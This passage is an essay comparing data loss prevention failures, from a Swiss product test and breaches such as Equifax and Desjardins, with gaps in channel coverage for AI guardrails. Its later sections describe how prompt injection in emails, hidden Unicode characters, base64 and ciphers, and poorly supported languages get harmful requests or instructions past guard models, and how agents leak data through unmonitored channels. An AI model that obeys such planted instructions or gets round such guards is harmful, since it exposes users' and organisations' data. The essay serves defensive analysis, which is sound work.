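# Lessons from data loss prevention failures for channel coverage in AI guardrails

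## What are data loss prevention systems and AI guardrails, and what is a channel?

Data loss prevention (DLP) means software and policies that detect sensitive data, such as card numbers, health records and proprietary documents, and stop it from leaving an organisation without permission. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use it. An AI guardrail does a related job for a system built around an AI model. It is a check outside the main model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions and can block them.

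Both kinds of check can act only on information that passes the point where they are installed, and information can usually take other routes. A channel is any path by which information can enter or leave a system, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. DLP products have been sold for about twenty years, and many of their failures happened on a channel that nobody was checking, or in a form that the check could not read. Guardrails for AI models that handle email, files and other software are much newer, and those models use many channels.

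### How data loss prevention works

*Newsletter 29* (2009), from the security firm ERNW, defines data loss prevention (DLP) as products that follow central policies and use deep content analysis to identify, monitor and protect data at rest, in motion and in use. The definition comes from a 2007 report by the analyst Rich Mogull, and the field still groups data into these three states. Data at rest is in storage, such as a database, a backup or a shared drive. Data in motion is travelling over a network, for example as an email or an upload. Data in use is open, like a document that an employee is editing. Data at rest is generally the easiest to protect, according to IBM's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* (as of March 2026), though a passer-by can still take it by picking up a USB stick from an unattended desk.

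A check's control point, the place in a system where it sits, depends on the state of the data. For data at rest, *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (Gupta and Singh, 2022) describes software that scans the places where files are stored. For data in use, a program on each employee's computer restricts copying, pasting, printing and transfers to USB drives. For data in motion, a device on the network inspects egress, the traffic leaving the network.

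Cloud services have added their own control points. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed them for email, file stores, chat, office applications, employees' devices, web traffic to outside AI services and, in preview, Microsoft's own AI assistant. The customer chooses which of these to monitor. When a rule matches, the software can warn the user, block the transfer, block it unless the user gives a reason, or quarantine a stored file.

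A Microsoft training page online in June 2026 opens with an imagined company whose DLP rules for email, SharePoint and Teams all work. A compliance review then finds that an employee downloaded a customer database, copied it to a personal USB drive and took it home. No rule was triggered because none covered the employee's computer. Microsoft recommends adding a control point on the device itself, which applies the same kinds of rule to USB copies, printing and text pasted into web forms.

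Once data reaches a control point, the software checks whether it is sensitive. The crudest method is a keyword list, which might block anything containing a project's code name. Another method is to look for a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row. Many harmless numbers fit that pattern, so products add further tests. Microsoft's documentation describes an internal validation step and a search for supporting matches close to the first one. For a card number, these could be an arithmetic check on the digits and a search for an expiry date nearby. Gupta and Singh still rate patterns as limited protection with many false positives (alarms about harmless material). An organisation that already holds the numbers it wants to protect can do better by comparing outgoing text with its own list, a method Microsoft calls exact data match.

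A document fingerprint protects a longer text. In the version Microsoft documented in March 2026, an administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and the software computes a hash from its words, a short value that identifies the text but can't be used to reconstruct it. The software compares outgoing documents with this fingerprint. Exact matching misses documents with even a small deviation. The administrator can instead set a threshold for partial matches, from 30% to 90% of the text, but a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

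A trained classifier learns from examples and suits documents such as legal contracts, whose clauses and layout vary too much for a pattern to match. Gupta and Singh say statistical methods can identify documents even after extreme modification, though methods that learn need a lot of processing and produce many false positives while they are learning.

These methods work only on content that the software can read. An encoding, such as base64, is a reversible change in how content is written, and it can hide the content from a keyword search or a fingerprint.

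Some DLP systems rely on labels instead of recognising content. They tag a file as confidential and use the tag to decide how to handle it. Gupta and Singh point out that the tag identifies only the file, so it doesn't protect the confidential data inside once somebody copies that data elsewhere. Information-flow control applies the same idea more thoroughly. The system labels data by source or sensitivity and uses the labels to decide where the data may go.

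### How guardrails work

Guardrails also have control points and detection methods. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, divides them by position. Input guardrails inspect what reaches the model, including the user's words, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory. Output guardrails inspect the model's replies and the actions it requests. Output guardrails take more time and computing because they must wait for the model's output and have more data to process. Toolkits divide the work more finely. *EffGen* (2026) has hooks at four positions around each step, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, as of June 2026, lists five stages and describes input and output checks as the most common.

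Some guardrails use the same detection methods as DLP. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) classifies Presidio as a guardrail. This tool finds and redacts sensitive content in the data that an AI model exchanges with other software, and it could be used in a DLP product with little change. Other guardrails are themselves AI models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a small language model trained to sort text into hazard categories.

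This second approach has a known weakness. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the words around the command, although what matters is that the action is irreversible. The paper presents a competing tool and is not a neutral source, but its criticism follows from the design, because Llama Guard is a text classifier.

### One office agent and its channels

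An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools. Suppose a support worker asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint. The agent can read the worker's mailbox, search the company's files and edit tickets in the support system.

The worker's typed request is the first channel. To get the complaint, the agent then issues a tool call, which is a request to run a function or service, together with the data it needs. In practice a tool call is a short piece of structured text. Toyoda and colleagues' sample contains the name of a function for reading files and the path of the file to read. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the function and returns the result. Here the result is the customer's email, and its text is another channel into the model. The screenshot attached to the email is a separate channel, because a check that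 reads text may be unable to read a picture.

Next the agent searches the company's files with another tool call, and the search phrase may contain the customer's name or account number. Many search systems convert the phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image. They compare it with the embeddings of stored documents and return the closest matches. The embedding may go to a separate database, perhaps one that another company runs, so it counts as a channel even though no human could read it. The passages that the search returns are a channel into the model.

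The agent then updates the ticket through a tool call, which writes text that other employees, and in some companies the customer, can read. Finally, the agent tells the worker what it has done. The system has also kept logs of the whole job, and perhaps a memory for later jobs, and those records are a channel to anyone who can open them.

That makes nine channels: the request, the email, the attachment, the search call, the embedding, the retrieved passages, the ticket update, the final reply and the stored records. A guardrail that inspects only the typed request and the final reply covers two of them. If the agent handed the file search to a second agent, the messages between the two would be a tenth. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measured leaks from agents' memory, retrieval and tools, and found that the channels an observer can watch explain the leaks better than storage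 location alone. An audit therefore probably needs to ask more than where the company stores its secrets.

Information can also pass through channels that nobody designed. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the size or timing of messages, from which an observer can infer hidden content. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the two cooperating parties stay within their access rights, so a permissions check would find nothing wrong.

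The email also introduces a second danger, prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI model reads to make the model follow the instructions of whoever wrote it. If the customer's email contains a line addressed to the agent, the agent may obey it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) explains that the cause is architectural, because data and instructions share one context window, the text that the model works from. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as one of authority. Whoever writes a web page or email has the right to decide what it contains but not to redefine the task that the user set, and the agent fails to separate the two.

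This has happened outside the laboratory. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a catalogued vulnerability from 2025 in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

Data can also leak without an attacker. The *Claw-like Agent Security* benchmark has 22 tasks in which a user asks for something ordinary, such as sending an email or uploading a file, and the material the agent attaches contains passwords or keys in plain text.

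### Coverage and accuracy

Whether a leak is accidental or deliberate makes a large difference to how much protection a set of checks provides. Take a system with five channels that carry equal traffic. Four of them have checks that catch 95% of leaks, and the fifth has no check. Coverage is the share of a system's channels that pass through some check, here four fifths. Accuracy is how well each check performs on what reaches it, here 95%. If accidental leaks spread over the channels as the traffic does, the system catches

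(4/5 × 95%) + (1/5 × 0%) = 76%.

Out of 100 accidental leaks, 80 go through the four checked channels, where the checks catch 76 and miss 4. The other 20 leave by the fifth channel, which has no check, so better detection on the other four can't catch 20 of the 24 missed leaks. Perfect accuracy on the four checked channels would raise the share of leaks caught from 76% to 80%, while a check on the fifth channel that caught only half of the leaks there would raise it to 86%.

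Someone who knows about the fifth channel and uses it gets through every time. For deliberate leaks, the relevant catch rate is therefore that of the worst channel, which is zero, rather than the 76% average. Even a person who picked channels at random would succeed on about one attempt in four, provided that failed attempts had no consequences.

Assuming equal traffic is a simplification that makes the gap easy to notice. If the unchecked channel carried 1% of the traffic, the system would catch about 94% of accidental leaks and its statistics would look excellent, but it would still catch none of the deliberate leaks on that channel. This is the reasoning behind complete mediation, the design rule that every access or transfer must pass a check that nobody can skip.

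Broader coverage can also come with less thorough inspection. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls. A simple gateway between an agent and its remote tools can read the full content of a request, but it checks only one of the 15 paths. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it receives only low-level facts such as file paths and network addresses. These counts come mostly from analysis of the designs, since the test runs covered four of the 15 paths.

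The best figures among these works on how much an uncovered channel can matter come from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of runs leaked sensitive data in the final answer. The share rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and shared memory were included. An auditor who read only the final answers would have missed the leak in 41.7% of these runs, or about three in five of those that had one. The study counted a message between agents as a leak if it contained a field the task did not require, even if no outsider saw it. The share of runs that did real harm, which the study did not measure, would therefore be lower.

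### Where the comparison is inexact

DLP often protects known items, such as particular account numbers or a particular form. Guardrails more often have to judge meaning, for example whether advice is dangerous or whether an email is meant to redirect the agent. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. It is easy to decide whether a text contains one of ten thousand account numbers written out in full. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof gives no error rates, so guardrails for such policies could still work well in practice.

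A model also rewrites what passes through it. An employee who forwards a contract usually sends it unchanged, so a fingerprint has a fair chance of matching it. An agent asked about that contract may summarise it, translate it or put two of its figures into a ticket. These are routine tasks, not attempts at evasion, but they may leave little of the original wording for a fingerprint to match.

DLP screens outgoing data, whereas guardrails also screen incoming instructions. In the office example, if an input guardrail misses the planted line in the email, no data escapes at first, but the agent may later follow the instruction and send data through a channel the attacker chose. A check on that channel would be the remaining chance to stop the leak.

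The last difference favours AI guardrails. A DLP product cannot read the mind of an employee who is about to send a file, but whoever operates a model can inspect its internal state (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and can often read its written reasoning. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually has less of this access. The written reasoning can also expose data. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Green and colleagues, which found that reasoning models frequently leak users' sensitive data there even when the final answer looks safe.

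## What did tests and breach investigations show about data loss prevention?

Few independent tests of DLP products are public, so most of the evidence on how they fail comes from investigations of large breaches. The best public test shows why a product can stop a leak on one channel and miss the same data on another. The organisations in the breach investigations had security checks, or were installing them, and lost data where a check was missing or had stopped working.

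### The ETH Zurich test

In 2015 a team from ETH Zurich, the software firm AdNovum and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, published a test of three commercial DLP products from major vendors, anonymised as A, B and C. The team installed each product on a workstation and tried to send test data out over the web, a channel that many organisations have to leave open. Trade magazines had rated some of the products highly without defining whom they were supposed to stop.

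The team defined three threats. The first is ordinary browsing, in which an employee uploads undisguised sensitive data, often by accident. The second is a malicious insider who leaks data on purpose and can use any browser feature, including scripts that run inside a web page, but can't reach the internet with any other program. The third is malware that has full control of the workstation, so it can send any traffic and may be able to switch off the DLP software.

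Each product had to enforce the same three rules. The first blocked any document containing an email address, using the pattern supplied with the product. The second blocked a made-up keyword of letters and digits. The third blocked a keyword that included punctuation, which browsers rewrite when they submit a web form. A product could enforce the third rule on a form only if it reversed the rewriting or read the text before the browser rewrote it.

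The team put matching content into text, Word, Excel and PDF files and into three kinds of compressed archive. It also copied and pasted text into a web form. It then sent this material in twelve ways:

- Four used the browser and sent the data plainly, in the parts of a web request that normally carry it.
- Five used the browser but put the data in an unexpected part of the request, encoded it with base64, or did both.
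- Three used a separate program, standing in for malware, which sent files plainly, then encoded, then in a request that broke the rules of the web protocol.

The team tried pasted text in all nine browser methods and files in six of the twelve.

| What left the workstation | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text, all nine browser methods | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
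| File from the browser, usual upload format | Stopped, except 7z archives | Stopped, with one rule failing on Word and Excel files | Stopped |
| File from the browser, sent raw without the usual wrapping | Missed | Stopped, with the same flaw | Partly stopped; missed PDF and gzip files |
| File that a script encoded in the browser | Missed | Stopped, with the same flaw | Missed |
| File from a separate program, usual format | Stopped, except 7z archives | Missed | Stopped |
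| File from a separate program, encoded | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| File from a separate program, malformed request | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three products could therefore stop the most common accident, a file uploaded in the usual way. This has some value, because negligence and system glitches caused about half of all breaches in an industry study the team cited. None of the products could stop a malicious insider or malware. An insider could get past A or C by disguising a file inside the browser, and past B by pasting the text.

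### Why the products missed different things

The team attributed these results to what each product checked, which the team inferred partly from when its alarm went off. If the alarm went off while the test program was still reading a file from disk, the product was checking files. If it went off only when data was leaving the computer, the product was checking network traffic.

Product B checked files as the browser opened them, so a script that changed a file afterwards could not evade the check. But B did not check the clipboard, so even plain pasted text went through. It also checked files only for the applications it supported, which did not include the team's separate program.

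Products A and C checked the clipboard and the workstation's network traffic. They stopped pasted text even when a script encoded it before sending, presumably because the clipboard check ran before the encoding. For files they had only the network check, which ran after the browser had prepared the upload. That check could recognise a plain upload in the usual format but missed every encoded one.

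Base64 encoding, which anyone can reverse, defeated a check that ran after the encoding but not one that ran before it. The order matters just as much when an AI agent summarises or translates a document before sending it on.

Some of the misses came from faulty checks that were already in the right place. Product A apparently couldn't open 7z archives, and B failed to enforce the punctuation rule in Word and Excel files. A vendor might fix these faults with an update, but A and C would have needed an additional control point to catch encoded browser uploads.

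The team used these results to draw up the minimum set of control points for each threat. It considered four places: files as a program reads them, the clipboard, network traffic on the workstation, and network traffic at a gateway between the organisation's network and the internet.

| Threat | Needed to prevent the leak | Needed to detect or investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browsing | Files and clipboard together, or either network check | Either network check |
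| Malicious insider using the browser | Files and clipboard together | Either network check |
| Malware with full control | No combination of the four is enough | The gateway check |

None of the three products had both the file check and the clipboard check. Going by the table, a company running A and B on the same workstation would have had both, at least in the applications that B supported. Nobody tested the two products together.

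The team pointed out that even that combination fails if another application disguises the data before the browser reads it. The recommended pair also covers only files and the clipboard, while the team's diagram includes typing as a third way for data to enter the browser. Somebody who retypes an account number from a printout passes both checks. A network check might still recognise the number if nothing encodes it on the way, which is a reason to keep one even against insiders.

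Malware that controls a workstation can disable every check installed there, but not the gateway, which runs on separate equipment. Although the gateway can't recognise disguised data, it can record which computer connected to which address and when. Investigators need those records later.

The test covered only three products and one protocol, and the software is now more than a decade old. Because the products are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether their vendors have since fixed them. The test also left out covert channels, though the team knew of no product on the market that claimed to handle them. The argument about order is less dated than the scores because it depends on where a check is placed, not on how good the product is.

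The vendors' descriptions of their products were unreliable. Only one of the three products came with a clear statement that it could not stop these deliberate leaks. Another vendor explicitly claimed that its product protected against insiders and malware, which the team found to be false.

### Product tests since 2020

No independent test of this kind appears to have come out since 2020. The closest candidates are tests of security service edge products, which are cloud services that filter the traffic between a company's staff and the internet. The testing organisation CyberRatings says DLP is one of their functions. Its chief executive, Vikram Phatak, called such a service "a black box in a black box" in *CyberRatings.org Announces Spot Check for Security Service Edge (SSE)*. A customer can't easily find out whether the provider's protection is current or how a policy change has affected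 it.

CyberRatings published a comparison of seven of these services in July 2025. Versa Networks, one of the vendors, lists results in *CyberRatings.org 2025 Comparative Test Report* (2025) for blocking malware and software exploits, resisting evasion, handling encrypted traffic and avoiding false alarms, but none for stopping outgoing sensitive data.

Miercom's *Cisco SSE Competitive Assessment* (2024) found that only Cisco's and Netskope's products could both control access to the AI services Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT and provide "full data loss protection" for them. But Cisco distributes the assessment and is named in its title, so it's hard to treat the result as independent. "Full" protection is also a strong claim given the Swiss results, in which well-reviewed products failed against base64 encoding.

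Buyers can also consult market reports and product directories. Radicati's 2025 report positions ten DLP vendors by market share and functionality, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *The Radicati Group Releases ‘Data Loss Prevention – Market Quadrant 2025’*. DLPTest's 2026 product directory lists the channels each product covers, but its information comes from vendors' documentation. Given what the Swiss team found about such documentation, a company probably has to measure its coverage itself. The team recommended this and argued that any administrator could do it by trying a leak and seeing whether the product reacted.

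Breach investigations partly fill the gap by describing in detail what happened when data got out. They can't show how often DLP works, because nobody publishes an official report on a leak that a product stopped.

### Equifax and the expired certificate

Equifax, one of the three main US credit reporting companies, had a check on the right channel, but the check stopped working and the company didn't notice. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reconstructs the breach largely from the accounts of Equifax and its security consultant.

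In March 2017, intruders found a known software flaw in the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. On May 13, attackers began using it to extract data. They searched other systems from there and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move beyond the 3 databases connected to the website into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the results out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections. The attack lasted about 76 days and exposed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people.

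Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for malicious activity. GAO does not call it a DLP product, but it worked at the same control point as a DLP gateway and, like one, had to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it. Decryption required a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that systems use to prove their identity, and the certificate had expired. The device let traffic it could no longer decrypt through uninspected instead of blocking it.

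On July 29 an administrator doing routine checks found the problem and renewed the certificate. After inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the website offline the next day. The device could evidently expose the attack once it could read the traffic.

Official accounts differ on how long the inspection had been down. GAO reported that the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that it had gone 19 months without renewal. Counting to the end of the attack instead of the beginning could explain part of the difference, but would raise GAO's figure only to about a year. GAO relied on Equifax officials for its date, while the committee's staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages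 of documents and interviewed former employees. By either figure, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the attack.

The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. A diagram of the company's defences would still have shown an inspection device on this channel, so an auditor working from the diagram would have counted the channel as covered.

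This could go on for so long because a device that inspects nothing raises no more alarms than one that inspects a clean network. Equifax could therefore learn very little from the absence of alarms. Regularly sending, on every channel, a harmless test item that should set off the alarm distinguishes the two cases. The Swiss team used essentially this method to find out what its three products were checking.

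Another remedy is for the device to block whatever it can't read. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which lets the traffic through. If Equifax's device had failed closed, the dispute website would have stopped working, and staff would probably have heard about the expired certificate within hours. The drawback is that each lapsed certificate causes an outage, and a company with 300 expired certificates might have had many outages.

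The certificate was only one cause. Equifax's list of staff to warn about software flaws was out of date, so the warning never reached the people responsible for the website, and a network scan a week later missed the flaw there. These were two more cases of a safeguard that existed but did not reach the system that needed it. Equifax had also not separated its databases from one another.

Equifax had also not limited how often anyone could query its databases, and the attackers' 9,000 queries were far more than normal operations needed. Such a limit can count requests without reading their contents, so the expired certificate would not have affected it. Equifax told GAO it had since introduced a new process for finding and patching flaws, new tools for continuously monitoring network traffic, and better separation between systems. GAO did not check how well these worked.

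### Channels with no working check

Desjardins, a Canadian financial group, was introducing its DLP system one channel at a time while an employee took data out through another. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020; PIPEDA is the federal privacy law) reports that the employee, who worked in the marketing department, copied personal information onto USB keys between March 2017 and May 2019. The breach affected close to 9.7 million people.

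Desjardins switched on DLP monitoring of email in 2018 and DLP filtering of web traffic in 2019. Neither applied to a USB key, so in the earlier arithmetic, coverage rose while the catch rate for this leak stayed at zero.

Desjardins's management had good reason to know about the gap, because an internal study for the DLP project had found a high risk of data loss through physical devices such as USB keys. A directive also forbade employees from storing personal information on devices that didn't belong to the company, but the computer systems didn't enforce this. Desjardins was installing a control that would eventually have ended the use of personal storage devices. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that Desjardins could have prevented or reduced the breach by making better use of its monitoring tools.

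Desjardins kept the data in two data warehouses, and the employee had no right to see the confidential part of the banking warehouse. Before the data reached the USB keys, colleagues who did have that right had copied confidential data into a shared folder that the whole department could open. The warehouse's access restriction did not apply to the copies. Information-flow control tries to remove this weakness, which an AI agent could reproduce by reading a restricted file and writing a summary into a shared ticket.

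Desjardins learned of the theft from police in Laval, who came across evidence of it during another investigation. The company then extended its block on removable storage to every line of business, cut back on shared folders and further divided the two warehouses.

The CIA also learned of its loss from outsiders, when WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the agency's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in the spring of 2016. A redacted excerpt of the report is public because prosecutors used it as evidence in court and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it, as his office explained in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

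The tools were on a separate software development network. The agency's main computer system had user activity monitoring and other safeguards, but the development network had no such monitoring and no effective controls on removable media, and its users shared administrator passwords. Removable media are only a plausible guess for how the data left, because the excerpt does not give the route.

The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It could not be more exact because the network recorded too little of what its users did. It added that if the thief had passed the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

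The development network nevertheless complied with every agency requirement at the time, because none called for monitoring on systems of this type. A compliance review can confirm that the channels listed in the requirements have their checks, but it can't reveal a channel that the requirements omit.

The evidence about Edward Snowden's leak from the US National Security Agency is thinner because it rests on what officials told Reuters, not on a published investigation. Current and former officials said the NSA had not installed its most recent anti-leak software at the Hawaii site where Snowden worked, in a story that the newspaper Dawn carried as *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013). The network lacked the bandwidth to install the software and make sure it worked, according to Time's *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site*.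 The government had ordered such protections after the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010, but it isn't certain that the software would have stopped Snowden.

### A channel with records

In a more recent case, the company did keep records of the channel. Google's DLP system monitored and logged "certain data transfers" to and from its network, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files, including designs for Google's AI chips and data centres, to a personal account after moving their contents into a different program and file format. Prosecutors stated that this helped him evade "immediate detection", but did not explain in the indictment which check it defeated.

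In December 2023, Google noticed a later upload to another personal account. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, more than a year and a half after the first one. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice announcement *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

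Google's system failed to prevent the uploads for a year, but its logs let the company trace them once it had a reason to look. The Swiss team had assigned this role to network checks for cases where prevention is out of reach. The CIA, by contrast, could not establish how much it had lost.

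## Why does changing the form of content defeat inspection?

Encoding files in Base64 got them past all three products in the Swiss test. Other changes of form that preserve the information can also defeat inspection, and many take little skill.

### The steps of an inspection

Suppose an employee emails an archive containing a Word document with the word "confidential" in it. A DLP product with a rule against that word has to identify the file type, unpack the archive and the document, decode the bytes into text, and search the text. If an early step fails, the search runs on the wrong material and finds nothing.

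Identification can fail because a file's name doesn't always show its real format. Products therefore check the bytes as well, but an unusual or damaged file may not match any format they recognize. Unpacking fails if the archive has a password, or if the product can't open that type of archive, as apparently happened with 7z files in the Swiss test.

Inspection tools often have to guess how to decode a file, because computers store text as numbers, there are many schemes for turning those numbers into letters, and files often don't state which one they use. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a DLP service, acknowledged in its documentation as of November 2025 that detecting the scheme is "inherently unreliable" for any such service, and that its own product may not always detect encoded files.

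A product can also decode the letters correctly but miss a second encoding on top of them. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of base64, which turns "confidential" into Y29uZmlkZW50aWFs. A rule looking for the original word doesn't match that string. Adding the encoded word to the list only partly fixes this, because base64 works on three bytes at a time and the result depends on where in the text the word begins. Hyphens or spaces between the letters also defeat the rule, and people may put them there for innocent reasons. The rule also produces false positives, such as flagging an email that says something "isn't confidential".

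Fingerprints tolerate somewhat more change. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) describes the usual method, which hashes short, overlapping runs of words. Changing one character changes the hash of every run that contains it, and rephrasing may leave no run intact. The paper's extended method allows gaps within a run and sorts its words alphabetically, so a reordered sentence, or one with a few synonyms, still produces some of the same hashes. This makes the index larger. With runs of three words and up to two skipped words, a text yields about six hashes per word instead of one, before any filtering. The extended method also cannot match base64-encoded text, because the encoding leaves no words to compare.

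### Why inspectors limit how deeply they unpack

People can put one encoding on top of another, and archives can contain archives. Suppose a product knows ten encodings but can't tell which of them somebody used, or in what order. One layer gives 10 possibilities, two layers give 10 × 10, and three give 10 × 10 × 10. A product that checks everything up to three layers deep therefore has

10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110

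sequences to try. A fourth layer would bring the total to 11,110. If each attempt took a thousandth of a second, three layers would take about one second per item and four would take eleven, which is a long time for a gateway that handles a whole company's email.

These totals are the worst case. Many wrong guesses fail immediately because the text contains characters that the guessed encoding never produces, so the product can drop those branches. But a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet turns any text into some other text, so the product needs another test to decide whether the result is language.

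Trying more sequences also causes more false alarms. A rule that fires by accident on one meaningless string in 100,000 would fire on about 1% of harmless items if it were applied to 1,110 decoded versions of each.

A depth limit also protects the inspector, because a small archive can expand enough to use up the inspector's memory. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes the general danger of overload in intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of an attack. Such a system only receives copies of the traffic, so it fails open when somebody overloads it. Ptacek and Newsham considered such overload extremely difficult to prevent. A DLP product that stops unpacking at a fixed depth avoids some of the danger, but its operator still has to decide whether to block or allow whatever lies deeper.

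### When the inspector and the recipient disagree

An inspector can complete every step and still be wrong about what the recipient will read. Engineers call this parser disagreement, where a parser is software that interprets raw bytes. Ptacek and Newsham's paper gives an early and very clear account of it.

Network traffic travels in small pieces called packets, and the receiving computer may reject some of them. An intrusion detection system has to predict from its own copy of the traffic which packets the recipient will accept. It may lack the information to do so, such as which operating system the recipient runs, how that system treats a faulty packet, or whether the recipient has run out of memory and is discarding everything.

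Two kinds of error result. In what Ptacek and Newsham call insertion, the inspector accepts a packet that the recipient rejects. If that packet holds a stray "x", the inspector might read "confidxential" while the recipient reads "confidential", and a keyword rule finds no match. In evasion, the recipient accepts a packet that the inspector rejects. If that packet holds the second "e" in "confidential", the inspector might read "confidntial".

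They tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all of them vulnerable to both errors and to overload. A better list of patterns wouldn't have helped, because the traffic doesn't contain enough information to determine what the recipient will do with it. The products are long out of date, but the argument applies wherever one program checks data and another uses it.

AI systems have a version of this problem in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each written character a number, includes a set of "tag" characters that don't appear on screen. They have legitimate uses, for example in the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that language models can read and act on them. In its example, an email looks ordinary to the person who receives it but contains a hidden instruction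 to delete the inbox, and an assistant asked to summarise the email might obey. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also found in its own tests that models and the programming languages around them can interpret the same characters in dramatically different ways. A human reviewer would see nothing at all. (Resizing an image can similarly make what a model receives differ from what a person saw.)

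### When the model can read what the guard can't

A guard that runs on every message has to use little compute, so it is often a much smaller model than the one it protects. The larger model may then be able to interpret a request that the guard cannot. Researchers have repeatedly shown that prohibited requests can get past guardrails when they are written in an encoding, a cipher or a poorly supported language.

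It is less clear whether the guards can't read such requests or read them and let them through. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Unread or Unenforced?*. They gave 100 harmful requests in each of 19 altered forms to two openly available guards, Llama Guard 3 (about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and WildGuard (about 7 billion). Neither guard blocked any of the requests in base64, and neither blocked more than 2 of the 100 in any of the twelve codes and ciphers tested. Inability to read the requests probably explains much of this, since the general-purpose models underlying the two guards could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 forms at all.

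The team then tested the guards with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal numbers whether a text is harmful. They trained it on plain English and applied it to the altered text. At first the probe suggested that Llama Guard had recognised 77% of the harmful requests in one cipher while blocking none. But Llama Guard's underlying model could not decode that cipher, so the team concluded that the probe was picking up superficial features of the text. After stricter controls, the clearest remaining case was text with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard blocked 83 of those requests and WildGuard 71, but the probe detected harmful content in about 8 that Llama Guard had passed as safe and about 7 that WildGuard had.

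The probe could not settle what happened with the ciphers, and it doesn't prove that a guard could have used the information to reach its verdict. Still, whether a guard can read the text affects what a developer should do. More training on which requests to block can help a guard that reads the text and misjudges it, but is unlikely to help one that can't read it.

Results for one guard may not carry over to another. With one alternative set of letter shapes, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 requests and WildGuard blocked none. Block rates should also be compared with those for harmless requests. Llama Guard blocked 23 in 100 harmless plain English requests on the same topics, and WildGuard blocked 45 in 100.

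A poorly supported language can open the same gap even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tested eight guard models on conversations in English and ten African languages. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven of the eight scored lower in the African languages. When the safety rules were also in the African language, Llama Guard 3 fell from 50 to 38 and NVIDIA's NeMoGuard from 37 to 1. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 97 to 78 and the 120-billion-parameter version from 95 to 52, so a larger guard is not a reliable remedy.

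Some of the drop may come from the test itself. Language models wrote the conversations, and Google Translate translated them. The team removed translations with low automatic quality scores, but native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages.

English isn't always the safest language, according to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). It covers 61 model configurations and ten languages, and 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. It measured models' own refusals, not separate guards, so it doesn't contradict the African results. A company would do well to test the languages its users speak instead of assuming which are weak.

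Training a guard on a few languages can extend its coverage to others. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains the guard on one or two well-supported languages from each, 13 in total. The guard is then supposed to apply what it has learned to the other 87. This saves the expense of collecting examples in every language, but depends on how similar the languages in each group are.

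### Converting text to a standard form

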